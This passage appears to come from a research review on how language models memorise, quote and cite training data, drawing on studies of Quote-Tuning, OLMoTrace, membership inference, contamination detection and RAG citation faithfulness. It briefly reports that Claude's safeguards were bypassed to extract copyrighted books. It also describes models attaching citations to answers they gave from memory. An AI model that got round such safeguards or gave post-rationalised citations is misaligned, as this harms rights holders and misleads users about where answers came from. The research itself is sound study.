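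The last step uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training on pairs. For a question $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from earlier and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the original model, relative to the rejected one.

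Zhang and colleagues chose the model's own answers over Wikipedia paragraphs as the preferred answers, partly because the model's answers already fit the question. Another reason was that earlier work had found that preference training works better on text the model itself generated.

They tested Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on three tasks. For the first two, they trained the chat version on Natural Questions only, so ELI5 tests whether the habit carries over to other questions. For the third, they trained the base version to continue Wikipedia passages from the first 32 tokens. The QUIP scores, in per cent, were:

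| Task | Original model | "According to" prompt | Best of 32 answers | Quote-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.2 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| ELI5 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 37.6 | 41.4 |
| Continuing Wikipedia passages | 25.7 | – | 47.9 | 59.2 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 130% comes from the last row, where the prompt is an excerpt from Wikipedia. The gains on the two sets of questions were 56% and 54%. Three other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, gained 30% to 50% on Natural Questions.

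The "best of 32" column gives the original model's scores when a program picks the answer with the most quotation out of 32. Those scores are close to the ones after Quote-Tuning, so the original model could already produce most of this quotation, and the training makes it do so on the first attempt.

Some answers also became more accurate. When asked who had won the most MVP awards in American professional basketball, the original model answered LeBron James, with four, but gave Bill Russell five in the same sentence. After training, the model correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six, and the answer's QUIP score rose from 3.9% to 60.6%.

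The evidence on overall answer quality is weaker. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the wording of answers overlaps with a reference answer, which rose from 22.4% to 24.2% on Natural Questions. But the reference answers there are Wikipedia paragraphs, so a model that copies Wikipedia will score higher even if its answers aren't right more often. On ELI5, where the reference answers come from Reddit, the score fell slightly, from 18.8% to 18.3%. Overall, quality probably stayed about the same.

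On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, even though the training didn't reward truth. The share of informative answers fell from 92.0% to 89.5% because the model declined to answer more often. For example, when asked whether rats are good at cooking, it replied that it had no information about their cooking abilities. Scores on four tests of general ability each fell by less than two points.

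### Finding the documents that match

Readers who want to see a quotation in context need an index that records where text appears in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The system compares an answer with all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) used to train the largest OLMo 2 model, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a 450-token answer.

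The search is this fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to one another in the list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps those with the least probable combinations of tokens, which favours long stretches and rare words. For an answer of 450 tokens, it keeps 23 stretches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. The user sees the matching words highlighted and can open the documents, most of which include the original web address.

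These links are external citations, and to produce them the developer needs the full training data and a large index, which for OLMoTrace is stored on 40 terabytes of fast disks.

Exact matching misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. Each new name interrupts the match and leaves short fragments that many files share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than the paper's own method did.

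### What a match proves

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents that OLMoTrace finds as causes of the model's answer, evidence for it, or citations.

A match is weak evidence that an answer is right, because a wrong or unhelpful answer can consist largely of matching phrases. When asked where the saying "monkey's uncle" comes from, the quote-tuned model answered that its origin is uncertain but probably dates from the late 19th or early 20th century. More than half of the answer's strings occur in Wikipedia, but the answer doesn't mention that, according to the relevant article, the phrase began as a sarcastic remark by creationists and first appeared in print in 1925. The QUIP score checks each string separately, so the matching strings in a sentence can come from different articles.

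Longer quotations can mislead too. The phrase "the Moon landing was faked" appears on pages promoting the theory and on pages debunking it. Restricting the corpus to Wikipedia reduces this problem, but OLMoTrace searches all of the model's training data.

A match often can't identify a single source either. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, traced the output of three open models through their training data. The first 50 tokens of the long matches typically occurred several times in the corpus, and in some tests more than 100 times. They also gave the models the first 50 tokens of a training document to continue. Between 9% and 14% of the continuations contained a match of at least 50 tokens, but only 1% to 2% reproduced the next 50 tokens of that document. Most of the long matches therefore came from other documents.

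Even if only one document matches, the model may not have needed it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens and looked for 50-token passages whose second half a model could complete word for word from the first. They found about 152,000 such passages for the model with 1.6 billion parameters. After they deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data, a new model trained from scratch could still complete up to 40% of them.

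The likely reason is that near-copies remained in the data. The researchers searched for text similar to a few randomly chosen passages and found near-duplicates every time. When they deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the rate fell to about 1%, and more of the remaining cases were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

They also showed that a model can learn a passage from damaged copies. They created up to 2,000 versions of a recent text, replacing some of its tokens with random ones. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on versions with about half of the tokens replaced could complete the original word for word. A search for long exact matches could miss these versions, even though the model learned the text from them.

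In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that completes a passage after seeing only near-copies of it has still memorised it, because they count near-copies as training data. They therefore reject the idea that such cases make word-for-word output poor evidence of memorisation. Their test is whether the model reproduces training text more often than comparable text it can't have seen.

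By that standard, the length of the match is crucial. The largest OLMo 2 model could complete the next 10 tokens of a Wikipedia passage from its training data 7.5% of the time. For passages outside its training data, it succeeded about a quarter as often, because the words were predictable. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%. A long match is therefore good evidence that the model memorised that text or a near-copy, but it doesn't show which copy. The 25-character strings used to compute a QUIP score are far too short to show memorisation.

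### More quoting means more copying

A model can quote at length only what it has memorised, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that this is between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four whole books almost word for word, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, both under copyright in the United States. Claude's safeguards had to be bypassed first, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued passages from books when asked to.

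Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend quote-tuning only on trusted public sources such as Wikipedia. They warn that others could use similar methods to extract private information. Even Wikipedia's licence requires people who reuse its text to give credit, which a quotation without a source doesn't do.

Models also copy when nobody asks them to. Barmina and colleagues measured how often outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data:

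| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

The highest figure is for OLMo 3 32B, which mostly reproduced programming exercises and code when given no prompt. The other models' long matches included many software licences and old newspaper notices. Such text is less sensitive than private data, but two of the models also reproduced passages that occur only once in their training data. All three were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the rates may not apply to chatbots.

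Nobody seems to have run this test on a quote-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap only with Wikipedia, so their results can't show whether the model also began to copy more from novels or personal web pages.

An experiment in the opposite direction suggests that it is hard to reduce unwanted quotation without also reducing the quotation users want. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of preference training to make models favour a paraphrase over text they had memorised. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 8B largely reproduced 1.6% of book excerpts, down from 15.6%. But it also got worse at reciting the opening of a famous public-domain book or poem when asked, succeeding 1.5% of the time, down from 26.5%.

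The researchers then trained a chat model, Tulu 3 8B, with an instruction that turned copying on or off. With copying on, it recalled 27.5% of the famous texts, almost as many as before the training. With copying off, it reproduced 7.6% of web excerpts, down from 19.9% before the training, but recalled only 10.5% of the famous texts. The instruction applies to all memorised text, so it can't allow quotations from Wikipedia while blocking those from a novel.

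## Can a model say what its training data contained?

Models can give a little information about their training data, but their answers are often wrong. Many give the wrong date for when their data ends, and those that give the right one may be repeating a date their developers trained them to give. They also can't reliably recognise an individual document they trained on. Some models can describe facts or habits that no training example states, but this doesn't mean they can list the examples.

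### Where an answer could come from

A model has no list of its training documents to consult. If someone asks whether a certain book was in its data, its answer must come from something else:

| Source of the answer | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus that describe training data, often that of older models | The answer repeats published descriptions, even where they are wrong for this model |
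| Statements that developers taught in later training | The answer first appears after that stage, and its wording occurs in the data for that stage |
| The model's familiarity with the text | The answer changes if researchers retrain the model without the text, and it is right even when seen and unseen texts are otherwise alike |
| A guess | The answer changes with the wording of the question and is no better than an answer about language models in general |

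### When does the data end?

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. They also asked each model for its cutoff, the date on which its training data ends. Some of the results were:

| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Cutoff according to the model | Drops in knowledge |
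|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Developers had published a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. Six of these models gave the same month as the developer, and the other 17 gave an earlier date.

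If models answer from documents, we would expect them to give cutoffs that are too early. Most text about a model's cutoff appears after its release, so its training data mostly covers the cutoffs of earlier models. Both gpt-oss models and OpenChat 3.5 answered September 2021, which is the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. They may have learned this date from text by or about ChatGPT. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may instead have trained gpt-oss-120b to be very cautious about what it claims to know. Searching the gpt-oss training data for the date would help decide between these explanations, but OpenAI has not published that data.

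GPT-4o's answer about its training cutoff looks more like a statement it was taught. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that the model gives the official date and denies knowing about any event from November 2023 onwards. The paper warns that a model's actual knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

Even a correct cutoff can be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well several models predicted each version. They define a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month it predicts best. For three models trained on the Pile, this was March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's effective cutoff was in 2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023.

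Cheng and colleagues found two reasons for such gaps. New snapshots of the web contain many old pages, and deduplication misses copies that differ slightly, so a model may see several old versions of an article along with the new one.

Copies also make it unclear what it means for a source to be in the data. FalconRW's training data excluded wikipedia.org, but the model still predicted Wikipedia's text from about January 2020 better than earlier or later versions, because other websites had copied it. If someone asked FalconRW whether it had trained on Wikipedia, either "yes" or "no" would be defensible.

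### Names and other taught answers

A model's name is a useful test of what it has been taught to say because we know the right answer. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) describes several ways models misidentify themselves, such as claiming to be another model or linking to OpenAI's service when asked for a link to their own.

Newer models are better at identifying themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4) named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though none gave its exact model name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which don't reason before they answer, were easily confused, especially about whether they were Claude. The reasoning models may have inferred their identity by reasoning, or their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to give the right name.

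When the training data is public, researchers can check where such statements come from. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, counted common self-descriptions in two pretraining corpora and in the data for two later stages of OLMo 2's training. The first of those stages uses example dialogues, and the second uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives occurrences per billion tokens:

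| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have access" | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |

The model's behaviour changed at the same point. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 referred to itself as an AI in 1.8% of its outputs after pretraining and in 31.1% after training on the example dialogues. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks each speaker's turn, the rate fell to 7.1%. So the model had learned to call itself an AI mainly when the formatting indicated that it was answering as an assistant.

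Šekrst studied statements about consciousness in small models, not reports about the corpus. Šekrst argues that a report is evidence for a state only if that state helped produce it, and that training on human preferences doesn't ensure this, because the people who rate the answers can't check the model's state.

Cutoff dates are different because developers know when their data ends. If they teach the model the right date, its answer is reliable, but the model is only repeating what they taught it. Developers can do this for a date or a company name, but hardly for each of several billion documents.

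### Does a model know what it knows?

A model might be better at reporting which facts it knows, since the answer depends on what it has learned. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 facts about US economic figures, share prices and interest rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. They first asked models to pick the right value, usually from four options. In a separate prompt, they offered each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing.

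| Model | Right value | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Guessing would be right about 27% of the time. The accuracy figures leave out questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, but the share of facts a model claimed to know is based on all the questions. The study's other figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the facts used to measure its accuracy, so the gap between its claims and its accuracy is somewhat smaller than it looks.

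The claims contain some information, since every model was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know than on the others. Part of this difference is because models are less accurate about recent months and also claim to know less about them. Among facts from the same period, the difference in accuracy was 18 percentage points for GPT-5 and 39 for GPT-4o.

GPT-5's denials seem to depend partly on the type of question. It picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the prices. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 and then picked the correct figure, $55.51. It may have learned a general rule that it doesn't know exact prices. Its denial could also be reasonable, since Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise some facts they can't produce.

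The claims also change easily with the prompt's wording. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to predict the values, it claimed to already know 39% of the outcomes. When they also told it to answer as if it were the month before, that share fell to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

These results also show that a model's knowledge can end at different times for different subjects. Llama 3.3 70B was close to guessing on financial facts after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know them until early 2023. On the news questions, its final drop came in September 2023.

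### Has the model seen this test?

A benchmark score means little if the model trained on the questions. One way to check is to name the benchmark and ask the model to reproduce it. Sainz and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for the first examples in a named split of a dataset, such as training or test. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) found that this method often fails, because the model may not remember those examples or its safety filters may stop it from copying them.

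Golchin and Surdeanu gave the model the beginnings of ten examples from each dataset split, named the dataset and split, and asked it to complete each example. They counted a split as part of the training data if the model reproduced one example exactly or two almost exactly. By this test, GPT-4's training data included the test splits of three of the seven datasets: AG News, WNLI and XSum.

When GPT-4 judged the matches, its verdicts on whether a model had seen a split agreed with those of human experts in 92% to 100% of cases. But the experts couldn't see the training data either, so the agreement doesn't show the verdicts were right. Better evidence comes from a version of GPT-3.5 that Golchin and Surdeanu trained on parts of three datasets. The method found at least one exact copy from each.

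A model can also produce a match because it has learned a dataset's format. In one WNLI example, the first sentence says that a dog chased a cat up a tree and continues, "It waited at the top." GPT-4 correctly completed the example with "The cat waited at the top." WNLI's second sentences typically replace a pronoun with a noun, so a model trained on a description of the dataset but not on its examples might give the same answer.

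The order of the examples is harder to guess. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) describes a quiz in which the model has to identify the next example in the dataset. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) checks, without asking the model any questions, whether it assigns a higher probability to the published order of a test file than to shuffled versions. The paper found no evidence of widespread word-for-word contamination in the models and benchmarks it covered.

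Tests on a newer model have been less encouraging. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on benchmark questions and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Three detection methods had average AUCs between about 0.51 and 0.56 before the reinforcement learning and between 0.47 and 0.57 after it, where 0.5 is chance.

### Measuring familiarity instead of asking

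Membership tests try to determine whether a model trained on a given text, usually by measuring how well the model predicts it. The idea is that text from the training data should be easier to predict. The difficulty is that some unseen text is easy to predict too, because it contains common phrases or resembles other documents. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, try to correct for this with the score

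$$L(x) - \lambda H(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the model's average prediction loss on the text $x$, $H(x)$ is its average uncertainty about the next token and $\lambda$ is a constant. A low score suggests that the model trained on the text, because it predicted the actual words well even where many others seemed possible. The correction raised the average AUC by up to 3.5% over earlier methods.

Many membership tests look better than they are because the seen and unseen texts differ in other ways. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) lists date, source, style and length as common differences.

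Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, hid surprising words in passages from books and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. About 82% of the passages the method flagged came from the supposedly memorised books, compared with 50% for random choice. But those books were popular, while all the unseen books came out in 2023. GPT-4 may also know a word like "Silmarils" from other texts about Tolkien.

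*Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2025) proposes a neuron-based test that has a similar problem. The test reached an AUC of 0.997 on news articles that all came from a single month, so it couldn't use dates to tell seen articles from unseen ones. However, the researchers created the unseen articles by having other models translate, alter or rewrite real ones, so the test may have learned to recognise machine-edited text.

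The most careful experiment avoids these problems by controlling what the model trains on. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with some of the data replaced. They paired documents by source, length and how well the model already predicted them, then included one document from each pair at random. They compared the new model with the original, which had trained on the same data without these documents.

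For 4,832 pairs in which the model saw one document exactly once, the results were:

| What the tester can use | AUC | Documents found at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 0.52–0.57 | At most 1.6% |
| A similar model trained on the original data in another order | 0.75 | 3.7% |
| The original model | 0.77 | 3.8% |

Suppose a tester who has the original model checks a collection in which one document in 500 was in the training data. At a 1% false alarm rate, more than 99% of the documents the test flags would be false alarms.

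Repetition makes a document much easier to detect. The test found 79% of the papers that the model saw eight times, although this estimate comes from only about 100 pairs. Sets of documents are also easier to detect than single documents. With the original model for comparison, 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of showing that the model trained on the set.

Without matched documents, a tester can easily mistake a model's familiarity with a subject for familiarity with a document. The text that Banaei and colleagues added was mostly scientific papers, and the model also got better at predicting papers it never saw. Log-probability per token rose by an average of 0.042 for those unseen papers, and by a further 0.023 for papers the model did see.

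This makes it unlikely that a model could recognise a single document by familiarity. It has no copy of itself trained without the document for comparison, so it is in a similar position to the tester in the first row of the table. The model might still have internal information that the tests miss. Researchers could find out by asking it about both documents in each pair, but nobody seems to have done this.

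A long word-for-word continuation is stronger evidence of training on a text than familiarity is. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that it still doesn't prove the model saw that exact text, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) confirmed this.

### Putting training content into words

Other experiments show that models can state or act on what they learned in training without a reminder in the prompt. In *Taken Out of Context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that always answers in German. The models could then behave like the chatbot without seeing any examples of its behaviour. This worked only when the training text included many paraphrases of the description.

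Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that a model can report facts that its training data only implies. They trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as making risky financial choices, without describing it. Afterwards, the models could describe the habit.

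These results show that models have access to what they learned, but not to a record of the documents they learned it from. In the city experiment, no document identifies the city as Paris, so there is no single source for the model to remember. The model would also give the same answer if one document had named the city. To show that it had a record, the model would have to tell these cases apart, for example by reporting whether it had read the name or worked it out from distances. BioCite gives a more direct example, since the model trained without identifiers could answer most questions but had no way to name the documents.

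*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), a later study of how models describe their habits, also suggests that they don't need to remember individual training examples to do so. It found that adding a single fixed direction to a model's internal activity could reproduce the whole effect. One direction can represent a tendency to take risks, but not a list of the examples that produced it.

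Models are much worse at describing behaviour that nobody has deliberately trained into them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user disagreed. These predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they answered the same questions about AI agents in general.

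This doesn't contradict the work by Betley and colleagues, because they gave each model one strong habit, while Blandfort and Pawar tested finer differences, such as which subjects a model gives in on most often. Blandfort and Pawar also found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour can improve its predictions of that behaviour, but the training also changes the behaviour.

Comparing a model's answers about itself with its answers about AI in general would also work for questions about training data. Researchers could ask a model whether a book was in its own training data and whether it was in a typical language model's. If its answers to both questions were equally accurate, the model would probably be relying on how famous the book is.

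## Does a correct citation show where the knowledge came from?

A correct citation doesn't by itself show where the knowledge came from. When a model correctly cites a document from memory, the document supports the answer, and the model has probably learned to connect that fact with the document's title. But it may have learned the fact itself from another text. Experiments on citation training mostly can't distinguish these cases, because they use facts that appear in only one document or facts that the model may have known beforehand. Researchers have found that models in systems with a search engine also attach citations to answers they gave from memory.

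### The case for yes

Khalifa and colleagues describe internal citation as "inherently tied to the model itself" and expect it to reflect the model's knowledge more faithfully than a search would. A search engine that adds a link to a finished answer has no access to the model's weights, so it would add the same link if another model had given the same answer. An internal citation comes from the same weights as the answer, and the training documents shaped those weights.

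Huang and colleagues go further and treat a correct citation from a model trained with active indexing as evidence both that the document supports the answer and that the model learned from it. They note that the documents with the most influence on an answer may not be the ones that state the fact, but they argue that active indexing removes this mismatch by training the model on each fact together with its document's title.

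After active indexing, a model trained only on the fictional RepliQA documents often cited the right one even where hundreds of other titles looked more suitable. It must have learned which title belongs to which fact from the document or from the generated questions about it. So the document helped cause the citation, though it may not have caused the answer.

A correct citation may not show where the knowledge came from, because the model writes its answer first and then generates an identifier based on the question and the answer. A transformer, the type of network used for these models, does the same calculation on the same words whether it wrote the answer or a person typed it in. The citation could still depend on information the model retrieved while processing the question, so the answer and the citation might have a common origin. But the model could also use the finished answer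 to find a title that fits.

The RepliQA model trained by Huang and colleagues identified the right source more often when they gave it the reference answer than when it used its own. The model can therefore cite a source for an answer it didn't produce, and such a citation can't be a report of how it arrived at the answer.

### When each fact has only one document

In BioCite, the corpus of invented biographies, every fact belongs to a single document, so a correct answer almost certainly comes from that document, whatever the model cites. BioCite is therefore a poor test of whether citations track the origin of the model's knowledge, because the document that supports an answer is also its origin. It is still a good test of whether a model can name a document.

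The wrong citations are more informative, because for over half of its correct answers, the model failed to name the document it had learned the fact from. The version trained without any identifiers also answered most questions correctly. So a model can recall a fact without recalling its source, which is some evidence that the two processes are at least partly separate.

The later experiments allow a rough check of whether the answers depend on the documents. Huang and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen-7B that learned the citation format but never trained on their corpus. The figures are percentages:

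| Question set | Answer score without the corpus | Answer score after active indexing | Citation precision after active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (Wikipedia) | 19.1 | 27.6 | 30.9 |
| ELI5 (web pages) | 11.5 | 17.6 | 29.3 |
| SciQAG (arXiv papers) | 65.9 | 66.6 | 32.6 |
| RepliQA (fictional documents) | 24.2 | 31.9 | 24.4 |

On SciQAG, the model did almost as well without the corpus. Unless GPT-4.1 rated the answers too leniently, most of those answers didn't depend on the copies of the papers from which the model learned its citations.

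The RepliQA result is more surprising because no model could have read these documents before. Some of the answers are probably easy to guess, such as Boston's free workshops for people with poor access to communications technology. Lenient marking may also have helped.

These are averages, so they don't show which answers changed. Comparing the two versions question by question would be a better check. If citations show where answers came from, the citations should be correct more often on the questions that only the trained version got right.

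The error check on the best RepliQA model also shows that a citation can be right when the answer is wrong, which happened in 6.2% of examples. If this was the version with a citation precision of 46.7%, those examples make up roughly one in eight of its correct citations. In these cases, the model had apparently connected the question with the document without recalling what the document says.

In 7% of examples, the model cited a supporting document other than the designated one. It could have learned the answer from either document, and checking that the cited document supports the answer can't show which one it learned from.

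### Other places the fact could have come from

Wikipedia facts are harder to trace because most models have already been trained on them. In preliminary experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles followed by their titles. This changed its accuracy on trivia questions from 34.7% to 31.3% and the accuracy of its citations from 59.6% to 61.4%. The model did about as well without the labelled articles, so they probably weren't the reason it knew the answers. It might have learned each fact from an earlier copy of the same article or from any other page that mentions it.

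Constrained decoding makes this problem harder to see. The model can cite only the roughly 100,000 documents in the experimental corpus, although its original pretraining covered far more. If it learned a fact from a newspaper outside that corpus, it can't cite the newspaper, but a citation to a corpus document containing the same fact counts as correct.

The model's answer and citation could also come from the practice text for active indexing, which restates facts from an article next to the article's title. If we deleted the article but kept the generated questions and answers, the model might well give the same answer and citation. The article would then be only an indirect cause, as the source another model used to write the questions.

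This matters most when the generated text is wrong, as in the answer that dates *Alias Smith and Jones* to the 1950s. A model that learned the date from that answer would cite the article on Jack Arnold for the question-writing model's mistake. The question-writing model might also add a correct fact that came from its own training data rather than from the article.

### A fact stated in three documents

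Suppose a town history, a survey of bridges and a travel guide all state that a certain bridge opened in 1931. A model trained on all three gives the right year and cites the town history. We then retrain it without some of the documents and get these results (the numbers are invented):

| Documents left in the training data | Chance of answering "1931" |
|---|---|
| All three | 99% |
| Any two | 98% |
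| Any one | 90% |
| None | 3% |

Removing the town history lowers the chance by one percentage point, so the model still answers "1931". Removing either of the other two documents alone has the same effect. These effects add up to three points, but removing all three documents together lowers the chance by 96 points. By the strict test, none of the documents is a causal source, although together they explain nearly all of the model's success.

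We could instead add the documents one at a time and average each one's effect over all possible orders. The first document adds 87 points, the second 8 and the third 1. Each document is equally likely to be in each position, so its average contribution is

$$\frac{87 + 8 + 1}{3} = 32 \text{ points}.$$

This average is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit in game theory. Here it gives the town history a third of the credit. The model's citation is correct in the sense that the town history supports the answer, but it leaves out the documents that contributed the other two-thirds. Citing the travel guide would have been just as correct.

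Many ordinary facts appear in several documents. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched for answers to two sets of questions in the 97 million web documents used to train nanochat, a family of small open models. For each question, they retrieved up to 100 documents, kept those that contained the answer, and had another model check whether the text really answered the question. They found at least one such document for 66.2% of 3,610 questions from Google searches and 70.9% of 10,570 questions about Wikipedia passages.

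Gu and colleagues then grouped the questions by the number of documents that answer them. Most had between one and 20, but some had more than 50. The nanochat models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 documents as on questions with five or fewer. Deleting one document would probably change little for such well-covered facts.

The documents do seem to matter as a group. One of these models answered 19.6% of the Google questions that had a supporting document, but only 0.8% of the others. However, the questions without a document may also have been harder.

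Abbas and colleagues had the same difficulty with passages in a prompt. To detect answers that came from the model's memory, they removed one passage at a time and measured how much less likely the answer became. This worked only slightly better than chance, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.67. They think the model can often get the answer from another passage or from memory, so the answer's probability drops only a little wherever it came from.

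A document can also influence an answer without stating the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) measured influence by how much a document changed the probability of the right answer when the model trained on it again. Even in the largest model tested, documents that state the fact had much less effect than those a tracing method had picked out, possibly because the model had already learned most of what the factual documents could teach it. The two kinds of document overlapped more for larger models and for models trained on more text.

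### Evidence from systems that search

When a model uses a search engine, the source is in the prompt, so researchers can change it and ask again. This makes it much easier to test whether the answer came from the cited source. The comparison with citing pretraining documents is only an analogy, because a model that doesn't use a retrieved passage can answer from memory, and what it remembers could have come from any of several training documents.

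*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. In the paper's example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a passage that says so. The citation is faithful if the model used the passage, but post-rationalised if the model already knew the answer and then looked for a passage that agreed. The reader sees the same answer and citation in both cases.

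One test found that between 12% and 57% of citations were post-rationalised. According to Abbas and colleagues, the test took a statement the model had already written, inserted it into a passage that gave no evidence for it, and checked whether the model cited that passage. The highest rate came from a condition designed to provoke this behaviour, so it shows how easily a model can attach a citation to a convenient passage, but isn't an estimate of how often this happens in normal use.

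Abbas and colleagues instead tested where the answer came from, by changing a date or number in the passages and checking whether the model still gave the old one. For example, the edited passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model answered that it began in 1037 and cited two of those passages.

| Model | Answers from memory | Of these, share with a citation | Answers from the passages: share with a citation |
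|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often gave no citations. The others cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so the presence of a citation gives almost no information about where the answer came from.

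The share of answers from memory depends heavily on the test's design. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share fell to 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by only two to five years and rose to 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The test therefore partly measures whether a model rejects implausible dates, and rejecting them may be sensible. An early version also left the old values in the passages' titles, where the model could read them. Correcting this reduced the share for Qwen2.5 7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

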